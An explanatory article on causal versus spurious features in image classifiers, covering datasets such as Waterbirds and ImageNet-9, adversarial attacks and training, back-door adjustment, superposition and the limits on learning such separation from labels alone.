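# Does separating causal from spurious features make image classifiers more robust?

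## What are causal and spurious features, and what counts as robustness?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Today it is almost always a neural network. Engineers train it on pictures that people have labelled, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its average error on those pictures is small. Plain training of this kind (empirical risk minimisation) favours any pattern that helps predict the label. Some of these patterns belong to the object and some to its surroundings.

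Several research groups have built networks designed to separate causal from spurious features, hoping the networks will keep working when the surroundings change and when someone tampers with the image. These are different problems, and a network can handle one but fail at the other. Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023) compared four such designs from 2020 to 2022 in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*.

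### Causal and spurious features

A collection of bird photographs might show most landbirds in front of trees and most waterbirds in front of water. The bill, feet and body outline are causal features because they belong to the object that the label names. The water is a spurious feature because it usually appears with the label "waterbird" in the training pictures but doesn't make that label correct. A gull photographed in a bamboo forest should still be labeled "waterbird".

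Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built exactly this collection and named it Waterbirds. They cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind got the matching background. In the test set each kind is split evenly between land and water. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the counts:

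| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the training pictures correctly. On the test set it would get half right and mislabel every landbird over water and every waterbird over land.

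Statisticians usually explain a correlation like the one between background and label by a confounder, a third variable that causes both. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which rise and fall together because both follow the phase of the moon; altering the tide would not brighten the night. In real bird photography, the photographer's location is a confounder, since a lakeshore has both water and ducks. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) uses the term in this strict sense, for a hidden cause of both the spurious feature and the label. Many papers on image classifiers, including one by Ness and colleagues, use it more loosely and call the background itself the confounder.

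The word "causal" is loose too. Ordinarily, a correlation is causal if changing one variable changes the other. Painting a duck's bill onto a photographed sparrow changes some pixels, but the bird is still a sparrow. Any causal arrow here runs from the bird to the pixels. The bill can be called causal in the sense that the person who wrote the label relied on it rather than on the pond, but most of the time "causal" just means "part of what the label names". Ness and colleagues define causal information as whatever defines the subject of the image, and count everything else as spurious, including lighting, camera angle and lens distortion. They accept that this definition has to stay qualitative for real photographs. Which features are causal also depends on what the labels are. If they were "lake" and "forest", the water would be the causal feature and the duck the spurious one.

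*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) gives a more precise criterion for a simplified mathematical model: spurious features add no information about the label once the causal features are known. Real photographs meet this condition only roughly, because when the bird is blurry, the water still helps in guessing the label.

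Papers use different names for causal and spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues call causal features "core", as does *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), whose example is a boat in front of a blue background. Work on image representations often uses "content" and "style". Other papers call the spurious side "context", which can include much more than the background. In one dataset, the contexts of a bear include "white" and "eating grass", which describe the bear itself.

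A spurious correlation in the data is also different from a classifier's use of it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word "shortcut" only when a model bases its decision on the correlation. The correlation can be in the training set without doing harm if the network has learned to classify images by the bird.

### Robustness to context shift

A context shift is a change between training and test data in how backgrounds or other spurious features correlate with labels. The simplest measure of robustness to this shift is accuracy on the shifted test data. If each test image is annotated with its spurious feature as well as its label, a stricter measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among all combinations of label and spurious feature.

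Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, on Waterbirds using standard training. It classified the training images perfectly in all four groups, but on test images its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The average stays high because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up only 56 of the 4,795 training images, so a classifier could misclassify every test image in that group and lose only 1.2 points of its average.

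Waterbirds has two labels and two kinds of background, and later studies mostly use images closer to ordinary photographs. *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (He, Shen and Cui, 2019) introduced NICO, a dataset of nearly 25,000 pictures collected through web searches. It covers 19 kinds of animal and vehicle, and each picture is labeled with its object and one of 188 contexts. Experimenters train on some contexts and test on others. In *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021), for instance, the training images show dogs on grass, in water, in a cage and so on, and the test set adds dogs at home, in the street and on snow.

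ImageNet-9 isolates the background more cleanly. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped photographs from ImageNet, the standard large collection with 1,000 classes, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from another picture of the same class, and in Mixed-Rand it comes from a picture of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two is called the background gap. It was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet; a ResNet-50 scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Comparing two pasted versions is better than comparing a pasted one with the original photograph, because cutting and pasting leaves its own traces. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) still uses this test, pairing the two versions so that the object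 keeps the same pixels, size and position and only the background differs.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) changes more things at once. Paid workers photographed household objects in their own homes, with the background, object rotation and camera viewpoint chosen at random. The dataset has 50,000 test images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On those 113 classes, networks from 2012 to 2018 performed 40–45% worse than on ImageNet. Backgrounds alone cannot explain the drop, since an upturned chair is hard to recognise against any background.

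ImageNet-A is even harder to interpret. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded many photographs in 200 ImageNet classes, discarded those that ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, and picked 7,500 clear images from the rest. Another network, DenseNet-121, classified about 2% of them correctly; the team estimates human accuracy at roughly 90%. Some errors come from context, such as labelling an image "hummingbird" because it contains a hummingbird feeder, and others from colour, texture or an odd shape. The photographs are unaltered, despite the word "adversarial" in the title, so ImageNet-A measures performance on difficult natural images and belongs with the tests of changed data.

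### Robustness to adversarial attack

An adversarial attack usually means making small changes to an image's pixel values, chosen to make a particular network give the wrong answer. The picture often looks unchanged to a person. Unlike a context shift, the attack targets one network and can alter any part of the picture, including the bird. An attacker could therefore still try to fool a classifier that completely ignored the background by changing the bird's pixels.

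A fair test needs a limit on how much the attacker may change. Write $x$ for the original image, as a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and $x'$ for the altered one. The rule is

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the limit and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ is the way of measuring size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the general formula. Three cases matter here:

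- The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them and take the square root.
- The l-infinity norm is the single largest change, so the attacker may alter every value in the picture as long as none moves by more than the limit.

The most common limit is 8/255 under the l-infinity norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

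An l2 limit instead caps the combined size of the changes to all the values in an image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, are 32 pixels square and have 3,072 colour values. With an l2 limit of 0.5, the attacker can change one value by half its range, or every value by a little over 2/255 of its range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys models under the usual benchmark settings, which are l-infinity limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an l2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack is hard to interpret unless the norm and limit are reported with it.

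Four attacks recur in the literature. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which finds the direction of change in each pixel value that would increase the network's error, then moves every value by the maximum allowed amount in one step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard test. PGD takes many smaller steps of this kind and brings the image back within the allowed limit after each one. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest alteration that changes the network's answer. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks, two of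 them improved forms of PGD, and has no settings for the experimenter to tune.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that changes of 3% can have an effect because they add up across many inputs. Suppose a network multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and sums the results, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With thousands of inputs, this shift can be large even when $\epsilon$ is small. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so networks tolerate it much better than attacks.

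Such a test measures adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Accuracy on unaltered images is called clean accuracy. A weak attack misses alterations that a stronger one would find, so the measured adversarial accuracy can be too high. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, nearly all scored lower than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%. A high score against FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

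The main defence is adversarial training. At each step the trainer takes a batch of images, attacks them using the network as it stands at that moment, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the network to classify the attacked images correctly. The next batch meets a slightly different network and so needs fresh attacks. Mądry and colleagues write the procedure as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

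where $\theta$ stands for the network's internal numbers, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the error and $S$ for the set of permitted alterations $\delta$. The inner part finds the worst permitted alteration of each image, and the outer part looks for the network that suffers least from it. Nothing in the formula says which pixels belong to the object.

Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks with this method. Bunzel's survey covers 186 models, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model it lists under the l-infinity limit of 8/255 is 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack and 93.6% accurate on unaltered images. The models in the survey lose on average between 3.5 and 17.5 points of accuracy on unaltered images, depending on the benchmark, compared with the same or a similar architecture without adversarial training.

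### Adversarial accuracy and adversarial drop

Some studies report the adversarial drop instead, which is clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy. They give it in points (the absolute drop) or as a share of clean accuracy (the relative drop). The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented models, with a third that gives the same answer to every picture in a balanced ten-class test:

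| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 23% | 12 points | 34% |
| B | 80% | 45% | 35 points | 44% |
| Constant answer | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 0% |

Model A's accuracy drops less than model B's on both measures, but B is right almost twice as often under attack, so B is the better choice against an attacker. A model can have a small drop because its accuracy was low to begin with. The constant model is useless, yet its drop is zero because an attacker cannot change its answer.

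The drop in accuracy is still useful for comparing two models with about the same clean accuracy, since any difference in the drop then comes from the attack. When clean accuracy differs as much as it does between A and B, the drop reflects both how well a model resists the attack and how poorly it does the task without one.

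## Why should separating them make a classifier more robust?

On Waterbirds, a network with standard training that relies on the background makes mistakes when the backgrounds change, even though the birds' shapes still match their labels. The argument for separation is that a network could encode causal information in one signal, C, and spurious information in another, S, and classify from C. Its prediction would then stay the same if only S changed.

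Separating causal from spurious features makes a classifier more robust to context shift almost by definition, and the hard part is getting a network to separate them. For adversarial attacks, the argument also assumes that the attacker's changes end up in S. That assumption needs support, since an attacker can alter the bird too. Several groups have looked for that support in causal graphs.

### Three causal graphs

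A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Papers on separating causal from spurious features differ in how they draw one for a labelled photograph.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, sort everything that produces an image into content and style. Both cause the image, but only content causes the label:

content → image ← style, and content → label

They assume that style is independent of content, so across a whole dataset the style gives no information about the label. Style and label become related only when we consider a particular image. Suppose a photograph shows a pale bird. If the day was foggy, the fog may account for the paleness, and the bird could be any colour. If the day was clear, the bird itself must be pale, which makes a gull more likely. Knowing about the fog therefore changes the best guess, even though fog has no effect on the species.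 If a network recovers the content exactly, the style gives no further information about the label. This graph fits Waterbirds badly, because the background and the label are correlated across that dataset's whole training set.

*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* treats the context as a confounder, which affects both the image and the label:

image ← context → label, and image → label

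This graph does allow for a correlation across the dataset, which can be removed by averaging over contexts. But the arrow from context to label is odd. The paper justifies it by saying that a model inevitably uses contextual cues, but that is a fact about trained networks. The person who labelled a gull in a bamboo forest paid no attention to the bamboo. So "label" means the network's prediction at the end of this arrow and the annotator's label at the end of the other.

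Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, reverse the arrow between image and label. Someone who writes a digit has a number in mind, and that number causes the image, together with the person's handwriting and any later manipulation such as a shift or rotation:

label → image ← manipulation, and handwriting → image

An attack is then an intervention on the manipulation. It doesn't change the process by which the digit and the manipulation produce the image, a property known as modularity. A network that had learned this process could use Bayes' rule to classify an image, estimating how likely each possible digit was to produce it and choosing the best. It would need a good model of the manipulation as well as of the digit, so on this graph, knowing which features belong to the object isn't enough. Zhang, Zhang and Li accept that there may be infinitely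 many manipulations and that a network trained on limited data may model them poorly, so they let their network adjust to the test images.

The graphs also differ on whether editing the pixels directly can change the correct label. In the *Causal Attention* graph, it can. The other two have no arrow from image to label, so a retouched photograph of a sparrow keeps the label "sparrow". This describes an adversarial attack better, but it also means the image has no effect on the label for the averaging method to estimate.

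### Averaging over backgrounds

That method is back-door adjustment. Write $X$ for the image, $Y$ for the label and $s$ for a background. An ordinary classifier estimates $P(Y|X)$, the probability of a label given the image as it stands. The adjustment estimates $P(Y|do(X))$, where "do" refers to a hypothetical experiment in which someone sets $X$ by hand, so that the background no longer influences which bird appears:

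$$P(Y|do(X)) = \sum_s P(Y|X,s)\,P(s).$$

This is the average of the predictions for this bird in front of each background, weighted by how common each background is overall.

Suppose landbirds and waterbirds are equally common, and 95% of each appear on the matching background. A water background then favours "waterbird" by 19 to 1. Now suppose a photograph shows a landbird over water, and the bird's shape favours "landbird" by 3 to 1. If shape and background are independent evidence, their odds multiply.

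| Evidence used | Odds, waterbird to landbird | Probability of "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| This shape over water, as photographed | 19 to 3 | 0.86 |
| The same shape over land | 1 to 57 | 0.02 |
| Average over both backgrounds | – | 0.44 |
| Shape alone | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |

The ordinary classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.86. The two backgrounds are equally common overall, so the adjusted probability is the average of 0.86 and 0.02, which is 0.44, and the answer changes to "landbird", which is correct.

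This answer, 0.44, is less confident than the 0.25 that shape alone would give. Both predictions in the average still rely on the background, in opposite directions, and averaging probabilities doesn't cancel the two effects exactly. Averaging the logarithms of the odds would cancel them, giving odds of 1 to 3, or 0.25. Which figure is right depends on the graph. If the context influences the label, 0.44 is the correct result of the hypothetical experiment. If the background has nothing to do with the label, the classifier should use shape alone and arrive at 0.25.

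In this example $X$ stands for the bird's shape, but a real photograph also includes the background, and no dataset contains the identical photograph with a different background. The network therefore has to estimate what it would have predicted with other backgrounds. This is easier if it represents C and S separately, because it can then keep C fixed, substitute other values of S and average the results.

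A simpler approach is to split the training set by context and look for features that work in every split. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* shows that this amounts to back-door adjustment with equal weights, and describes two problems with it. The formula needs examples of every class in every context, but pictures of some combinations, such as fish in the sky, are scarce. Merging contexts into larger groups fills the gaps but causes over-adjustment. For instance, birds in the sky have their wings spread, so a network that learns to ignore whatever distinguishes sky pictures from other groups will also ignore wings.

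### Do attacks work through spurious correlations?

A typical attack changes the pixels far too little to replace a pond with a forest. Even so, Zhang, Gong and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability originates in networks' excessive focus on spurious correlations between style and label. They expand the prediction as

$$P(Y|X) = \sum_s P(s|X)\,P(Y|X,s)$$

and write the same sum for the attacked image. An attack could change the first factor, which is the style of the image, or the second, which is the probability of the label given both image and style. Small attacks hardly affect style, they reason, so attacks must work through the second factor, which they describe as the association between label and style.

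This last step doesn't follow. The sum is an identity of probability theory, so it would hold whatever $s$ represented, even the day of the week the photograph was taken. The second factor also depends on the whole image, including the bird, so it would change in the same way if the attack had made the network misread the bird's bill.

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, reach a similar conclusion by treating the spurious pattern as a confounder. They define the confounding effect as the difference between $P(Y|X)$ and $P(Y|do(X))$. An attack raises $P(Y|X)$ for some wrong label. Because people can't see the alteration, Tang and colleagues assume that $P(Y|do(X))$ is unchanged, so the whole increase must be confounding. The definitions guarantee this result, because any change that affects the network but not a person counts as confounding,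 wherever it is in the picture. In one of their examples, a network recognises the digit 1 by counting vertical edges. Those edges are part of the digit, so they would be causal features under Ness and colleagues' definition.

Tang and colleagues also tested their method on artificial images in which geometric shapes define the class and coloured blocks merely accompany it. Attacks on a normally trained network mostly altered the blocks, while attacks on a network trained with their method altered the shapes. They regard this as a success, since changing the shape changes what the image depicts. The test shows that attackers exploit spurious features when a network relies on them, but also that an attacker can target the object when the network stops relying on the blocks.

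Even on this view, back-door adjustment does not help against ordinary attacks. As Tang and colleagues point out, it requires the confounder to be observable. In these attacks the confounder is a pattern too faint to see, so nobody can list its values.

### Robust and non-robust features

Better evidence that attacks exploit real correlations comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, and code the label $y$ as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

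$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst alteration $\delta$ that the rules permit:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps the network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can manipulate it to make the network misclassify them.

To test whether such features exist, they altered every CIFAR-10 training image, within an l2 limit of 0.5, so that a network trained in the standard way would assign it to a chosen class. They then relabelled the image with that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, who might see a picture of a dog labelled "horse". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

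When they chose the new classes at random, the fresh network scored 63.3%, where guessing would give 10%. When they moved every class to the next one in the list, it scored 43.7%. The second result is more surprising because all the visible evidence in the training set pointed to the wrong class. A network that had learned from what people can see would have misclassified nearly every test image. The tiny alterations must therefore carry patterns that go with the right class in ordinary photographs. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the network scored 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with shifted ones.

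Another experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to the original. The rebuilt image keeps mainly the features that this network uses. They gave it the original's label and applied plain training to the rebuilt set. As a control they did the same with a plainly trained network. These are the accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set:

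| Training method and images | Unaltered images | Attacked, l2 limit 0.25 | Attacked, l2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Plain, rebuilt with a plainly trained network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Plain, rebuilt with an adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. This was still far less effective than adversarial training, and it required an adversarially trained network to begin with, so it wouldn't save computation as a defence. But the result is evidence that part of the vulnerability comes from the data. Some attacks don't depend on the data in this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could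 learn nothing useful about ordinary images.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues cite the relabelling experiment as consistent with their account, because the network did well without the genuine content. But "non-robust" and "spurious" are different categories. The definitions of robust and non-robust features mention only the label and the permitted alterations, and say nothing about which features belong to the object. All four combinations are possible:

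| | Survives small alterations | An attacker can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Outline of the bird | Faint texture in its plumage |
| Spurious | A lake filling half the picture | Faint texture in the water |

The experiments don't establish whether the non-robust features were on the objects or around them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these results, suggests that people may miss these features because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because they can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. Neither reason would make a pattern spurious, since a texture in a dog's fur, for example, is part of the dog even if no one can see it.

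A network that used only causal features might rely on the plumage texture, and attacks on that texture would succeed, while one that used only robust features might rely on the lake and fail when the background changed. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training can even increase a network's reliance on backgrounds.

### Attacks where no feature is spurious

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task with no background. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Points in each class are spread evenly over a sphere, with radius 1 for one class and 1.3 for the other, and both spheres have the same centre. A point's class depends only on its distance from the centre. Its direction is uncorrelated with its class, so plain training has no spurious correlation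 to pick up.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack then moved points along their own sphere, which never changes the correct answer, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The nearest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were much farther apart, at 1.25.

It is possible to call direction a kind of style and to say that the network should have ignored it. But no correlation between direction and class exists in the data, so removing one can't be the cure. The trouble lies in how accurately the network learned the boundary, which a simpler network makes visible. Its boundary has the form

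$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the point after a rotation. The network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside this range, and yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A typical point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker moves the point towards an axis where the coefficient is wrong. With 50 million training points the same network got every coefficient right, and no adversarial examples remained.

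Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If it is correct on a share $p$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions this is 2.33 divided by 22.4, or roughly 0.10. The features that the classifier uses make no difference to the limit.

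The result carries over only partly to photographs, which aren't spread evenly over spheres. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59, so a much more robust classifier than the one they trained is geometrically possible. Even for the spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies almost all natural and attacked points correctly after training on a modest number of examples. The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that attacks always exploit spurious correlations, but they can't show how much attacks on photographs rely on them.

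### Newer explanations

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a different geometric explanation. It examines the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the set for each class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while the natural photographs in a class varied in only 10 to 20, depending on the measure. Most of the images in the larger set look like noise to people. Because each class's set fills nearly the whole space of images, it comes close to every photograph, and a small alteration is enough to move a photograph into the set for another class.

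Across 18 networks, those with higher adversarial accuracy had sets of lower dimension, though even the most robust had about 250 dimensions, compared with 10 for natural photographs on the same measure. This correlation is somewhat circular because Salvatore and colleagues sampled each set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident. If a network is easy to fool, the samples barely change from the noise, so they vary in almost every dimension. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that attacks need smaller changes per pixel as image resolution rises, but it leaves open whether this is due to high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks themselves.

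Another explanation concerns the way networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature gets its own direction and the directions overlap a little, an arrangement known as superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with every direction of length 1, then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

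The sum is interference from the other features. An ordinary image activates few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features until their combined interference imitates a feature that isn't in the image.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the vulnerability of small artificial networks closely followed the number of features they stored per dimension, but left open how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of vulnerability. In toy networks that store 100 features in 20 neurons, they measured a correlation of about 0.99 between the two, and adversarial training reduced both. They also reinterpret the relabelling experiment, arguing that the alterations teach a new network something because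 they activate combinations of useful features.

Their evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. No one can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity down into a small number of features. The autoencoder reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that they used a different proxy for superposition in the toy networks.

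Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism more directly. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. In one version, all the inputs are independent, so no input is spuriously correlated with another class. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely matched the directions the theory predicts. In CIFAR-10 image classifiers, the overlap between classes predicted the side effects of attacks well when the team forced all information through two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly with ten (0.16). The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

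On this account, a feature's robustness depends partly on how the network arranges it, so the same feature can be safe in one arrangement and easy to attack in another. Keeping the background out of C wouldn't solve the problem, because the bill, feet and plumage can still interfere with one another inside it.

But superposition can't be the whole explanation. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many features networks store per neuron before and after adversarial training. The number fell on hard tasks or in small networks, as Gorton and Lewis would expect. It rose on easy tasks when the networks had capacity to spare, even though those networks also became more robust.

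## Can a network learn the separation from labelled images alone?

Class labels don't mark which parts of a picture belong to the object, so a network must use patterns across many pictures to separate C from S. In general, this separation is not identifiable from images and class labels alone, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it. A method that finds it must therefore also use other information or make an assumption.

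### Images without labels

A representation is disentangled if each underlying factor in the data affects a different part of it. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method is guaranteed to learn such a representation from images alone unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

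A small example shows why. Suppose two numbers determine every picture: the length of the bird's bill, $z_1$, and the amount of water, $z_2$. They are independent, and each follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A scatter plot of many pictures is a round cloud before and after the rotation, so $u$ and $v$ are independent and have the same distribution as $z_1$ and $z_2$. Since $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be calculated from $u$ and $v$, a program that draws pictures from $u$ and $v$ can produce exactly the same collection.

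A network that stored $u$ in C and $v$ in S would mix bill and water in both signals, and no number of pictures would provide evidence against it. Its C and S would still be independent, so it would get a perfect score for separation.

The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. They can be remixed in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on every old one without changing the distribution. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this holds even with infinite data, but that real images may have structure that favours the right solution. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of finding that solution, but a method could still succeed in practice.

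Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks on seven collections of simple pictures, such as coloured shapes. For each collection, they used six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points. They measured disentanglement with six scores. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point explained the rest.

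The team found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Settings that scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice in only 59.3% of trials on another. Training adds random noise to the representation, and stronger penalties made the parts of this noisy version less correlated. Unexpectedly, they generally made the parts more correlated in the noise-free version, which researchers normally use.

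### What class labels add

Labels can rule out the rotation. Suppose a bird is labelled a waterbird exactly when its bill is longer than average. Then $z_1$ predicts the label every time and $u$ only 75% of the time, so a classifier trained on enough labelled pictures will use $z_1$.

This works because the water in that example is independent of the label. In Waterbirds, only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong background. If there were none, shape and background would predict the label equally well, and more such images would not help a network choose between them.

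The 240 exceptions do favour shape, but a network can memorise them instead of learning shape. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes a hypothesis that networks quickly learn a simple pattern that fits most examples and memorise the rest. For instance, a network might label green pictures "cow" and beige ones "camel", and memorise the few cows on beaches. It would make no errors in training but misclassify every new cow on a beach. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 fits this description, since it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly but made errors on the test images.

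Errors in the labels make the problem harder. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with coloured handwritten digits from two sources. In the first, the label depends on the digit's shape but is wrong 25% of the time, and a colour that usually matches the label is added afterwards. In the second, the label depends on the colour but is wrong 15% of the time, and the shape usually matches the label.

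| Images | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is causal, source 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape is causal, source 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Shape is causal, sources pooled | 75% | 85% |
| Colour is causal, source 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour is causal, source 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Colour is causal, sources pooled | 75% | 85% |

The pooled data sets are identical, including how often shape and colour are both right (63.75%). A method that is given only the pooled images and labels must give the same answer for both data sets, so it will be wrong about one of them. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that any set of images and labels generated by causal and spurious features could also have been generated by a different choice of causal features that includes some of the spurious ones.

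Photographs usually have more accurate labels than these digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) argues that plain training has a good chance of success if annotators label pictures almost without error and in the same way everywhere. It predicts trouble when examples are scarce, because spurious patterns are often easier to detect than the object.

### Several training environments

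The two cases in the table can be told apart once someone records which source each picture came from. Arjovsky and colleagues call such a source an environment, meaning a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one country or one camera. Cows might stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Because the link between cows and green varies, a classifier should not rely on it. Researchers usually shuffle their data before training, which destroys the record of where each picture came from.

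Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns the idea into a training objective. Let $\Phi$ be the part of the network that turns an image into features, $w$ the classifier that acts on those features, and $R^e$ the average error in environment $e$. The objective is

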